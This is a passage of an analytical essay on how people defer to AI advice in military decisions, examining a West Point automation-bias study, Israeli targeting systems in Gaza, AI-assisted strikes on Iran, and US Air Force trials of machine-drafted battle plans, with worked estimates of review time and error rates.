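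A better measure would include only the rounds in which the participant was wrong and the AI was right. The paper does not report that number, but it can be roughly estimated from the practice scores. If cadets were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, they were wrong in about 59 of the 258 rounds with correct advice. They switched in about 29, so they rejected good advice roughly half the time. By the same estimate, the public gave about 382 wrong first answers and switched 78 times, a rejection rate of about 80 percent.

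These estimates are rough, because time pressure probably made the real rounds harder than practice, and a slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would change the number of switches considerably. Still, they show that two nearly identical percentages can result from quite different behaviour. By these estimates, the cadets were better than the public both at accepting good advice and at resisting bad advice.

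Even a corrected figure would not necessarily measure algorithm aversion, because the cadets would have done well to ignore the advice altogether. Over the whole experiment, the AI was right about half the time, and the cadets did considerably better on their own, at least in practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the cadets' distrust of the system from their confidence in their own answers.

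### Two different figures for switching

The paper also gives two different sets of rates for how often people changed their answers after advice of any kind. In its summary tables, cadets switched in 14 percent of rounds and the public in 23 percent, but its discussion of the results gives averages of about 6.5 and 11.6 percent. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Counting the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, would not explain the lower figures, because it would only reduce the public's rate from 23 to about 20 percent.

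The discrepancy affects how persuasive the advice appears. The advice was right at random half the time, so it contradicted the participant's first answer in about half of all rounds, regardless of the participant's skill. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, cadets switched in about 28 percent of disagreements based on the summary tables, or 13 percent based on the lower figure. In both cases, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the absolute rates.

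### Cadets responded to claims about testing

Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when they read that the source had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way (p < 0.001). They switched about as often for the AI (6.5 percent) as for the human analyst (6.1 percent). In the comparable public sample, the description of testing made little difference (11.7 against 11.4 percent), and people switched slightly more often for the AI than for the analyst (12.1 against 11.1 percent). These figures all come from the lower set of switching figures, so the differences between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

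Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that cadets calibrate their trust well. That is fair given what the cadets knew, since it makes sense to listen more to a source that others have tested and to care less whether it is a person or a program. But the description of testing was unrelated to how often the advice was right, so an unfounded assurance swayed the cadets as much as a sound one would have. A commander who is told that a drafting tool has been tested would need to know what the tests covered.

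For these cadets, most of the influence came from receiving advice at all, and labeling it as coming from AI rather than an analyst added little. This is relevant to how much AI drafts would change decisions in a headquarters that has always relied on drafts from its staff.

The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans (a net figure of −7 percentage points), whereas the public clearly agreed (+27). The cadets' scepticism may have helped them in this study, where the AI was no more accurate than a coin flip, but it could hurt them when a system is highly accurate.

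### The nine-country survey and the argument for training

Horowitz and Kahn originally ran the survey that supplied the public sample to study how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). They combined measures of knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index, and compared it with how often people switched their answers after advice from the AI.

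Horowitz and Kahn's model predicts the most switching among people with a modest background in AI. They switch in 25 percent of rounds, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. They suggest that complete novices are wary of AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and people who know it well become more careful.

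The curve is plausible, but it shows how often people switched answers, not how often they were wrong. Switching from a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as the reverse. The sample also included few experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

Skill and stated reliability had modest effects in the larger survey, which sampled the public. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Describing the source as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, whether the source was an AI or a person. A well-tested human analyst was the most persuasive source, but people preferred the AI when testing was incomplete.

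Kahn and colleagues use the curve to help explain the cadets' results. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the background index, well past the point where switching peaks, while the comparable public sample averaged 0.25. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, so the researchers suggest that such education reduces automation bias. In their model of the rounds with wrong advice, however, background in AI did not predict who made the mistake. The model tested only a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve, but its results do not directly support the training explanation.

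The study did not assign some cadets to AI training and others to none. The cadets also differed from the public sample in nationality and setting, and 28 percent of them were women, compared with 57 percent of the public (the model adjusts for sex). The public took the survey before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets took it two and a half years after. The paper argues that the delay hardly matters, because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. This argument is more convincing for performance on the task than for attitudes toward AI. American students of the same age, surveyed in 2025, would have made a better comparison group.

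Kahn and colleagues say that they cannot prove the effect of training. Defense One was less careful when it headlined its article on the study *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). In the same article, Horowitz says that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Cadets are also years away from commanding a brigade. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. This is debatable, because two decades earlier the Weasel study tested people with Air Force and Army experience, and an Israeli experiment has examined targeting recommendations.

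### Answering first, and answering only one question

The study's main limitation for a commander who approves drafts is that every participant looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before seeing any advice. They then saw that answer again beside the advice. A commander usually sees the draft first and so, for example, has already read "three hours" before considering how long a river crossing should take. Only a commander who gave the staff specific guidance beforehand is in a similar position to the cadets.

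People who have already made a judgement can compare the advice with it, and they may feel that changing their answer would be admitting a mistake. Both would tend to reduce the influence of the advice, so 8 percent may well understate the influence on someone who starts from a finished draft. Some researchers recommend asking people for their own judgement first to reduce overreliance, so the cadets may have had a safeguard that most headquarters lack.

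The flight-planning experiment loosely fits this suspicion. Its poor draft was on the screen from the start, and draft influence toward the bad route was 30 points, compared with about 8 for the cadets. But the flight-planning groups had ten pilots each, and the two tasks had little in common. In the Weasel study, some planners copied an omission even after working by hand first. To measure the effect of order, Kahn and colleagues would have needed another condition in which the recommendation appeared before the picture.

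The task was also much simpler than reviewing a plan. In the easier rounds, cadets could work out the answer from three visible features, but a commander can't tell from a map whether the enemy will blow up the bridge. A cadet who rejected the advice still had a complete answer and lost no time, whereas a commander who rejects a course of action may have no plan until the staff writes another. Cadets also couldn't accept only part of the advice, while a commander can change the start time and overlook the assumption behind it.

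Kahn and colleagues also note that their design could detect only commission errors, not omission errors. Both possible answers were on the screen, so no cadet could overlook an option, as a commander can when a draft leaves one out.

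## Targeting recommendations in Gaza and Iran

Israeli and US officers have had to judge machine-generated recommendations about whom and what to bomb, whereas the West Point cadets who took bad advice only gave wrong answers in a survey. Public knowledge of how the officers reviewed these recommendations comes mainly from anonymous testimony, official denials and guesses based on the number of targets. A large experiment on Israeli military personnel also produced a result that at first seems to contradict the testimony.

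A target recommendation is much narrower than a draft order. It names a person or a building, and the reviewer mostly says yes or no, so the survival rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers approve.

### The 20-second reviews

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination (Abraham 2024, *‘Lavender’*). According to The Conversation, a companion program called Where's Daddy? tracked these people and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families. Another system, Habsora or "the Gospel", proposed buildings and facilities as targets.

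Six intelligence officers who had worked with such systems spoke to Abraham. According to a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check thoroughly why the machine had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure the target was male. The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, which drew on the same interviews, quotes a user who handled dozens of targets a day and described having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

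The 20-second figure is an officer's estimate of their own routine, not a timed measurement, and the two quotations may come from the same person. The description of the check is at least as informative as the number. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman whom the system marked by mistake, but spending longer on that check would not reveal that a man had been marked by mistake.

A lack of time doesn't fully explain the short reviews either. At 20 seconds each, an officer could review sixty names in twenty minutes. These officers may have had many other duties, and the one quoted in the Guardian did say that the routine saved a lot of time. Still, such a small total suggests that somebody had decided the names did not deserve more time.

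*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that hurried reviews probably resulted from a mix of automation bias, pressure to produce many targets, and tired analysts. "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets," an intelligence officer says in an account carried by Ynetnews. The pressure may have started at the top. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

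Automation bias is harder to find in the testimony. An officer who calls themselves a stamp of approval does not seem to trust the machine too much, and may only have been following an order. Another officer, who had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October, told Abraham that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier. This officer is describing emotional distance, which could speed up an approval whether or not they believed the recommendation.

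### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts", and said that it requires those analysts to verify independently that each target complies with international law and the IDF's own restrictions. In a reply to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The IDF also says that it strikes only military targets and operatives and applies the rules of proportionality and precaution.

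The officers' and the military's accounts are partly compatible, because an army can order its analysts to make independent checks and an analyst can still spend only 20 seconds on one. A written rule is poor evidence of what people do in practice. But the accounts conflict on two points. The officers say the army waived the requirement for a thorough check, while the military says the requirement applied. The NZ Herald also describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that uses a percentage score, which is difficult to reconcile with the description of it as a mere database.

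The same newspaper account describes more layers of review for the Gospel. The algorithms propose coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other military targets, an intelligence analyst vets them, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Both descriptions of review may be accurate for different systems, units or months of the war. Buildings whose coordinates went into a bank before a battle could have received far more attention than the names of junior militants in October 2023.

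The military defended its procedures again in September 2026, after the Venice Film Festival showed a documentary about them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, trained air force officers and military lawyers take part in targeting decisions. The newspaper adds that any formula for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official was never meant to make approval automatic, and that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight because civilians had appeared near the target. The military complained that it could not answer specific allegations because the filmmakers had not shown it the film.

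If the story of the diverted missiles is accurate, officers overrode a strike that had already passed review. The story offers little evidence about whether the person targeted was a militant, which is the judgement that Lavender supplied. The article also relies on what the newspaper "has learned" from sources it mostly doesn't identify, so it is no easier to check than the officers' testimony.

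### Error rates that commanders accepted

Later reporting focused less on how many seconds an officer spent and more on how much error the system allowed. The documentary *NAZA* takes its title from the Hebrew acronym for expected collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, and that the film is about orders and policies, not departures from them. According to Screen Daily, the film says commanders considered a "15% error rate" acceptable, and its officers describe a military that wanted quantity more than pinpoint accuracy.

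Ynetnews reports that the military approved Lavender for wide use after an intelligence unit checked a random sample of its predictions and concluded that the system was 90 percent accurate. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), a former British army officer with Israeli military connections says that target officers were apparently content with a probability of 80 percent.

These numbers measure different things. The 80 percent is a threshold for confirming one target. Officers who use it will also confirm many targets with higher scores, so their overall error rate could be well below 20 percent if the scores are sound. The 90 percent describes a batch of predictions, and its meaning depends on which predictions the unit sampled. If the unit sampled people whom Lavender had marked, about one in ten of them was not a militant. At that rate, roughly 3,700 of the 37,000 targets that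 the Guardian's headline said the AI identified would not have been militants.

The 90 percent figure would be far more alarming if it came from a sample of the whole population. Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 of them militants, and a system classifies 90 percent of each group correctly. It would mark 27,000 militants and 97,000 other people as militants, so 78 percent of the names on its list would be wrong. The Ynetnews wording fits the first reading better, but an officer who hears only "90 percent" could not tell which reading is correct.

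If senior commanders had measured the error rate and accepted it, an officer who quickly approved nearly every name was relying on the machine about as much as they intended, which is not clearly automation bias. In that case, the senior commanders had already accepted that some of the dead would be the wrong people. They could still have shown automation bias themselves, for example if they trusted an error rate that came from a small sample or that rose as the army widened its use of the system.

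The filmmakers play down mistakes. Abraham told Screen Daily that the real issue was the mass killing of civilians "in a calculated way, with full knowledge". Some of the testimony supports treating this as a separate matter from deference. One officer described hundreds of cases in which he knew that a family was at home, with a television on or a baby crying, and cleared the bombing anyway. He explained, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." He had information that a reviewer spending 20 seconds on a Lavender target lacked, but it did not change his decision, and neither would more scepticism about software.

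The 24 soldiers are not a random sample of the army, and the directors chose which of their words to use. The directors say they checked the allegations several times with several people. The witnesses also admit to conduct that they could be prosecuted for, which perhaps makes it less likely that they invented their accounts, but their numbers may still be imprecise. The testimony does not include how many recommendations reviewers rejected.

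### An experiment with a replica of the targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross tested deference directly. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants read strike scenarios with information from either the AI system or human intelligence officers, then decided whether to approve each strike.

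*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* is a University of Haifa project description written before the researchers had results. It asks whether personnel would defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or rely more on people because AI has limits and is difficult to hold to account.

Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human officers than when it came from AI, especially when they expected many civilian deaths, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026) adds in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information eliminated the gap. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, is slightly more cautious, reporting that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion to AI and encouraged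 more thoughtful evaluation of its recommendations. According to a commenter on Schneier's post, the second experiment supplied three points of source data with each scenario.

The same reader reports that men approved more strikes than women, and that participants who felt more vengeful toward the adversary or held conservative political views also approved more. Technological literacy was related to how sure participants felt about their decisions. These are correlations, but they suggest that the machine is only one influence on the person reviewing its output. In the weeks after an attack like that of 7 October, an officer's desire for revenge might affect approvals more than the machine's recommendations do.

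This study is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. It used a realistic copy of the software and a much larger sample than the West Point study, made up of serving or former members of the relevant military. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the automation bias claim so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without having been tested, and he seems right. He also notes that this is a single study with clear limitations. His account and the abstract give the direction of the gap but not its size, and a gap of two percentage points would have very different consequences from a gap of twenty.

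It is less clear that the aversion was a mistake. If the human and machine reports contained the same information, treating them differently was inconsistent, but that doesn't show which group decided better. In a scenario with many expected civilian deaths, the people who hesitated because a machine was involved may have reached the right answer for a poor reason. Algorithm aversion harms a military operation when it leads officers to reject sound targets, but it also protects civilians if the target is wrong or the attack disproportionate.

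Adding detail to make recommendations "explainable" can close the approval gap between machines and human officers in two ways. People may approve more of the machine's recommendations, or fewer of the officers'. In the first case, better explanations lead to more strikes, which is good only if the added strikes are lawful and the intelligence is sound. But three selected pieces of data may make a bad case look as convincing as a good one.

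The Australian Army Research Centre, by contrast, describes simulations in which AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to battlefield decisions. The researchers suggest that participants trusted what they could perceive directly, and they warn against concluding that such tools will have no effect in real operations. An intelligence officer in Tel Aviv rarely has such an independent view of a man in Gaza, because most of the officer's information about him comes from the same surveillance data that feeds the system.

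### Relative and absolute deference

The experiment and the testimony can both be accurate because they describe different quantities. Relative deference is how much more readily people approve a recommendation from a machine than the same recommendation from a person. Absolute deference is how readily they approve the machine's recommendations at all, and its most dangerous part is the share of flawed ones that they approve:

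relative deference = (share approved when a machine is the source) − (share approved when a person is the source)

flawed recommendations passed = (flawed machine recommendations approved) / (all flawed machine recommendations)

*Black Box Warfare* measured the former and found it to be negative. It did not measure how many flawed recommendations got through. Invented numbers show how little one says about the other. Each row gives the share of flawed recommendations that a group of reviewers approves:

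| Invented group | From human officers | From the machine | Relative deference | Flawed machine recommendations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient with everyone | 90% | 80% | −10 points | 80% |
| Strict with everyone | 20% | 10% | −10 points | 10% |
| Strict, but favours the machine | 5% | 10% | +5 points | 10% |

Someone worried about civilian deaths should prefer the group biased toward the machine, because it stops nine out of ten bad strikes. The lenient group shows algorithm aversion but stops only one in five.

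The Lavender testimony has the opposite gap. It describes almost complete deference in absolute terms, at least for male targets, but doesn't compare this with deference to a human source. Given the same orders and the same demand for targets, the officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names might have spent just as little time on names from a trusted colleague. If so, replacing the software with analysts would not have made the review more thorough.

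Reviewers can be averse to a machine only if they know one is involved. According to the NZ Herald account, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not specify how the intelligence had been derived. A general reading such a report would have been in the same position as the participants whose information came from human officers, or in a position the experiment did not clearly cover. Participants in the experiment were told the source, and an organisation that hides it removes the cue that made them hesitate.

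Survey conditions also differ from war in ways that probably matter. Participants had no commander demanding more targets, no further names waiting for review and no recently killed comrades to avenge. Nobody could die in a strike they approved or in a rocket attack they failed to prevent. Another commenter on Schneier's blog wondered whether people behave more carefully when they know that researchers are watching, which is a reasonable worry about any such study. But that caution would tend to lower approvals for both sources, so it does not easily explain why participants approved the machine's recommendations less often. Wartime pressure might likewise raise approvals for both sources and leave the gap between them unchanged.

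The paper's background section, as that commenter quotes it, says that trust in Lavender reportedly grew until "many operators" approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The officer's estimate does not support so strong a claim. The section also attributes the quick approvals to trust, but the testimony is at least as consistent with obedience.

A decisive experiment would mix flawed recommendations with sound ones, vary whether they came from a machine or a person, and give some participants a quota. Researchers could then count how many flawed recommendations participants approved in each condition. They would have to define "flawed" carefully, because a strike on a real militant can still be unlawful.

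### More targets from a sceptical reviewer

Shereshevsky thinks the number of recommendations is a more serious problem than deference. In work with Yuval Shany, he argues that the laws of war allow but do not require armies to attack lawful targets, and that armies have often held back, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find or strike everything. Software removes that last limit. In his example, a human-led process might identify a hundred legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate fifty in a day.

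The effect on approved strikes can be enormous even among reviewers who distrust the system. Fifty a day is 18,250 a year. Suppose that officers approve 90 percent of the human process's targets but only 40 percent of the machine's:

human process: 100 × 0.90 = 90 approved targets a year

AI system: 18,250 × 0.40 = 7,300 approved targets a year

These officers show strong algorithm aversion, but they approve 81 times as many targets. An experiment that gives every participant the same number of scenarios cannot detect this difference. Examining a single approval decision would not reveal it either, since each of the 7,300 strikes could pass a legal review on its own.

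Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such software or would hit as much as its analysts could find. Ben Daniel, whose essay fiercely condemns the Israeli campaign, maintains that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI. His opening anecdote could support or undercut that claim. When Netanyahu was told that the army lacked approved targets, he reportedly answered "I don't care about targets" and demanded that it bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed without a list. The software's main effect may have been to give officers and lawyers something specific to approve.

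One remedy that Shereshevsky and Shany consider is to presume a strike illegal if it relied on such a system and its expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another is to forbid AI-assisted strikes that harm civilians unless the target is of high value. Both would work whether or not the reviewing officer trusted the machine. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

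The options that a draft leaves out are a problem in targeting too. In the commentary *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines aircraft with minutes of fuel left and a screen on which the AI has highlighted one building. The scenario is not evidence from an operation.

### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, was under way by 28 February 2026. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group ARI, cites a Washington Post article from 4 March which reported that the Pentagon was using AI in the strikes. Much of the discussion concerns Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, the software helps operators identify and strike military targets and routes proposed strikes through the chain of command for approval.

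That description shows that Maven has a step for human approval, but not who approved the strikes on Iran, what they examined or how often they refused. ARI asserts that automation bias and short decision times "systematically" turn supervision into rubber-stamping. In light of *Black Box Warfare*, the part of that claim about automation bias needs more support than it has. An article in the Global Security Review instead calls it a persistent misunderstanding that officers approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. But the article describes how targeting is supposed to work, so it has the same weakness as the Israeli military's statements about its rules.

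The worst known incident is the strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people according to *The Influence of AI Systems on Military Decision-Making* (Qalyoen, 2026), a Leiden University bachelor's thesis that summarises other reports. The thesis mentions an allegation that the attackers relied on outdated imagery, describes AI involvement as a possibility raised in those reports, and notes that the Pentagon was investigating. This evidence is too weak to count Minab as a case of a commander deferring to a machine.

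If the allegation about old imagery is correct, a human analyst working from the same image could have made the same recommendation. The case would still be relevant to the review of drafts, because an officer who checks a proposed target against that image will find that it matches. Careful study would lead to the same approval as a quick look, unless the officer asked when the image was taken or had access to a newer one.

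Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The concern is reasonable, and the Gaza testimony gives it some support. But the hearing did not establish that AI systems worked faster than humans could review their output over Iran.

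### The arithmetic of a thousand targets a day

Critics often infer from the pace of the strikes that nobody could have reviewed them properly. Responsible Statecraft puts it bluntly, arguing that human beings cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day. Whether that is true depends on how many people share the work:

time per target = (number of approvers × hours available) / number of targets

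One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping would have about 86 seconds for each (86,400 seconds / 1,000 targets). Twenty people sharing the work around the clock would have about 29 minutes per target. The table also shows the times for 2,000 targets, because the figure in Qalyoen's thesis is "thousands" of targets in 24 hours.

| Approvers on duty at any time | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 2,000 a day |
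|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 60 | 86 minutes | 43 minutes |

Keeping twenty approvers on duty around the clock takes sixty people working eight-hour shifts, which the US military could staff. Reviewers may also have started long before the first missile was fired. Planners can approve a fixed site such as an air base weeks ahead, in which case the 24 hours measure how fast the force could shoot. One approval may cover several strikes on different parts of the same target.

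The actual time could be much shorter than the table suggests. If the rules reserve a certain kind of strike for one general, the first row applies to those strikes, even with nineteen other approvers available. Approvers also need breaks, and some targets appear suddenly and disappear within minutes. An average of 29 minutes could include an hour on a command bunker and ten seconds on a truck.

The same calculation for Gaza starts with 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 429 a day, which would give twenty approvers 67 minutes for each. Spending half an hour on each of Lavender's 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or a little over three weeks for a hundred officers working eight-hour days. That would be hard but possible for an intelligence service at war, yet one officer reports having spent 20 seconds on each name.

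So a fast campaign can leave time for careful review, but reviewers may not use it. To find out how approvers reviewed targets in Iran, investigators would need to know when each approver opened and signed a file, what evidence they looked at in between, and how many proposals they refused. Software that routes approvals up a chain of command may well have recorded some of this already.

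## US Air Force trials of machine-drafted courses of action

Since 2025, the US Air Force has run trials in Las Vegas in which software drafts plans for simulated battles alongside the battle managers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. It is easier to study how officers review a machine's output in these trials than in the targeting of Iran, where the evidence depends on records the Pentagon may not release. The Air Force has published figures on how fast the software works and how many of its plans are usable, but very little about what the battle managers did with those plans.

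### Ten plans in eight seconds

The trials are called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams get about two weeks to build a tool for one small part of a battle manager's job, and crews then try it on invented problems.

The first round, in April 2025, dealt with which actions are possible, permissible and desirable for an object on the map, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four company teams and a military coding team worked with US and Canadian battle managers, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. In the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026), Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the laboratory, said that average decision time fell sevenfold.

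DASH-2, held that summer, focused on matching weapons to targets. Six company teams and one military team watched crews do the job unaided, then built tools to help them. The organisers compared crews' work with and without the tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software answered in under ten seconds, and that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

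Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, said human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. He added that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle ones, which take more expertise to catch. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. A reviewer who checked only the plan's range, fuel and timing would miss that error.

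The Department of War says the software was about as accurate as the humans, which is compatible with Claude's account if the humans also made many mistakes. The department also says the machines generated 30 times as many options, which at equal accuracy would include 30 times as many bad ones. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and the department says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. If the tool produced 6,000 options, 1,800 would not work at 70 percent validity, and 600 would not work at 90 percent.

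### What the 97 percent means

In the DASH-3 trial in September 2025, the software had to draft fuller courses of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, again with six company teams and one military team. Some problems were routine, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged. In others, the planners had to investigate a strange electromagnetic signal or protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

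Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that the software could produce plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard.

Most of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* come from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project. The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training, put them under time pressure and gave them about 20 pages of unfamiliar material. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The software got the same material, but the company behind the 97 percent figure had first normalised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets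 and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan in the project's model.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. The Air Force has not published the scores of the other tools or the best human crew. Comparing the best crew with the average tool would presumably have shown a smaller gap.

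Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, explain viability as whether a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. It is hard to know how strict the test was, because the Air Force's account doesn't identify the judges or their scoring rules. The account also omits the number of plans scored, which matters because 32 viable plans out of 33 would also give 97 percent, and with so few plans the tool's true rate could plausibly be as low as 84 percent. Viability is also a low standard for a commander, who wants to know which plan is best. A plan that succeeds but loses twice as many aircraft as necessary could still pass.

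The 97 percent figure is also not evidence that developers had fixed the cloud problem from DASH-2, because the simulation could not fully include weather. The organisers introduced weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, said that some of the machine's outputs were "about 80% solutions", and that this increased her trust in it. The figure was her impression of how much of the work the software had done; nobody reported that operators kept 80 percent of the decisions in a draft. It doesn't conflict with the 97 percent, because a workable plan can still need finishing, and she may have been describing a different tool.

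### When a veto improves the plan

Frost predicts that people and machines working together will outperform either alone. The published DASH-3 figures don't test this prediction, because they compare machine plans with human plans and include no score for machine plans that humans had reviewed.

Whether review helps depends partly on what replaces a rejected plan. Suppose a crew rejects 80 percent of the flawed plans it sees and, by mistake, 5 percent of the sound ones. The change in the share of viable plans is:

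change = (flawed share × 0.80 × replacement's chance of being viable) − (sound share × 0.05 × replacement's chance of being flawed)

The tool percentages below come from the trials, but the figure for the crew's skill is hypothetical. The calculation assumes that nobody reviews the replacement plan and that it is no more likely to be flawed than any other plan from the same source.

| Viable before review | What replaces a rejected plan | Viable after review |
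|---|---|---|
| 97% | The crew's own plan (48% viable) | 95.6% |
| 97% | Another plan from the tool | 99.2% |
| 70% | The crew's own plan (48% viable) | 79.7% |
| 70% | Another plan from the tool | 85.8% |

In the first row, a fairly skilled crew makes matters worse because it sees so few flawed plans that its mistaken rejections do more harm than its correct ones do good. Even a crew that caught every flaw would have to reject fewer than 3 percent of the sound plans to improve on the tool. This is the trials' strongest argument against undue distrust, although a planner working on a familiar problem would surely do better than 48 percent.

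In the second row, the same crew removes most of the remaining errors because it can reject a plan without writing a new one. Having several drafts ready makes a veto easier and more useful. But if a tool doesn't account for cloud, its next plan may also rely on an infrared weapon, in which case the figures in the second and fourth rows are too optimistic.

### The missing measurement

The published results of the DASH trials do not include how often operators changed a machine's plan, rejected one, or accepted one that would have failed. Without these figures, the trials provide evidence about the quality of the drafts but little evidence about how much operators deferred to them.

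Some of the data may already exist. The Department of War says the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teaming during DASH-2, but the published findings don't include acceptance rates.

In May 2026, a larger trial called MASH linked tools for all three earlier tasks, so that one program's output became the next one's input. A flawed match between weapon and target could therefore pass into a complete course of action before a person looked at it. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley describes the operators as expert evaluators who looked for faults in the software's logic, and quotes a captain whose team finished five or six taskings with the tool in the time one had previously taken. The captain called the options accurate, but the article doesn't report how many his team rejected. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the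 data analysis was still going on (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

The most recent round looks more promising. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes laboratory software that assessed runs with and without the vendors' tools in real time and showed everyone the metrics. Such software could probably also log what a crew does with each draft.

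The log would need to contain every plan the software generated, the ones it displayed, the plan the crew submitted and the time in between. Judges who did not know which plans came from a machine would then score both the draft and the submitted version. Each review would fall into one of six groups:

| What the crew did | The draft was sound | The draft was flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted it unchanged | Correct approval | Commission error |
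| Changed it | Improvement, harmless edit or new error | Repair, or a change that missed the flaw |
| Rejected it | Mistaken rejection | Correct rejection |

Comparing the draft with the submitted plan would also give the survival rate. To measure the draft's influence, the organisers would have to withhold it from some randomly chosen crews.

They would also need to plant mistakes. To estimate how often crews approve flawed plans, to within about 10 percentage points, they would need roughly 96 reviews of flawed plans. If only 3 percent of plans are flawed, crews would have to review 3,200 plans in total. Planting one flawed plan in every five would reduce the total to 480. More reviews would be needed in practice, because the same crew's judgements tend to resemble each other.

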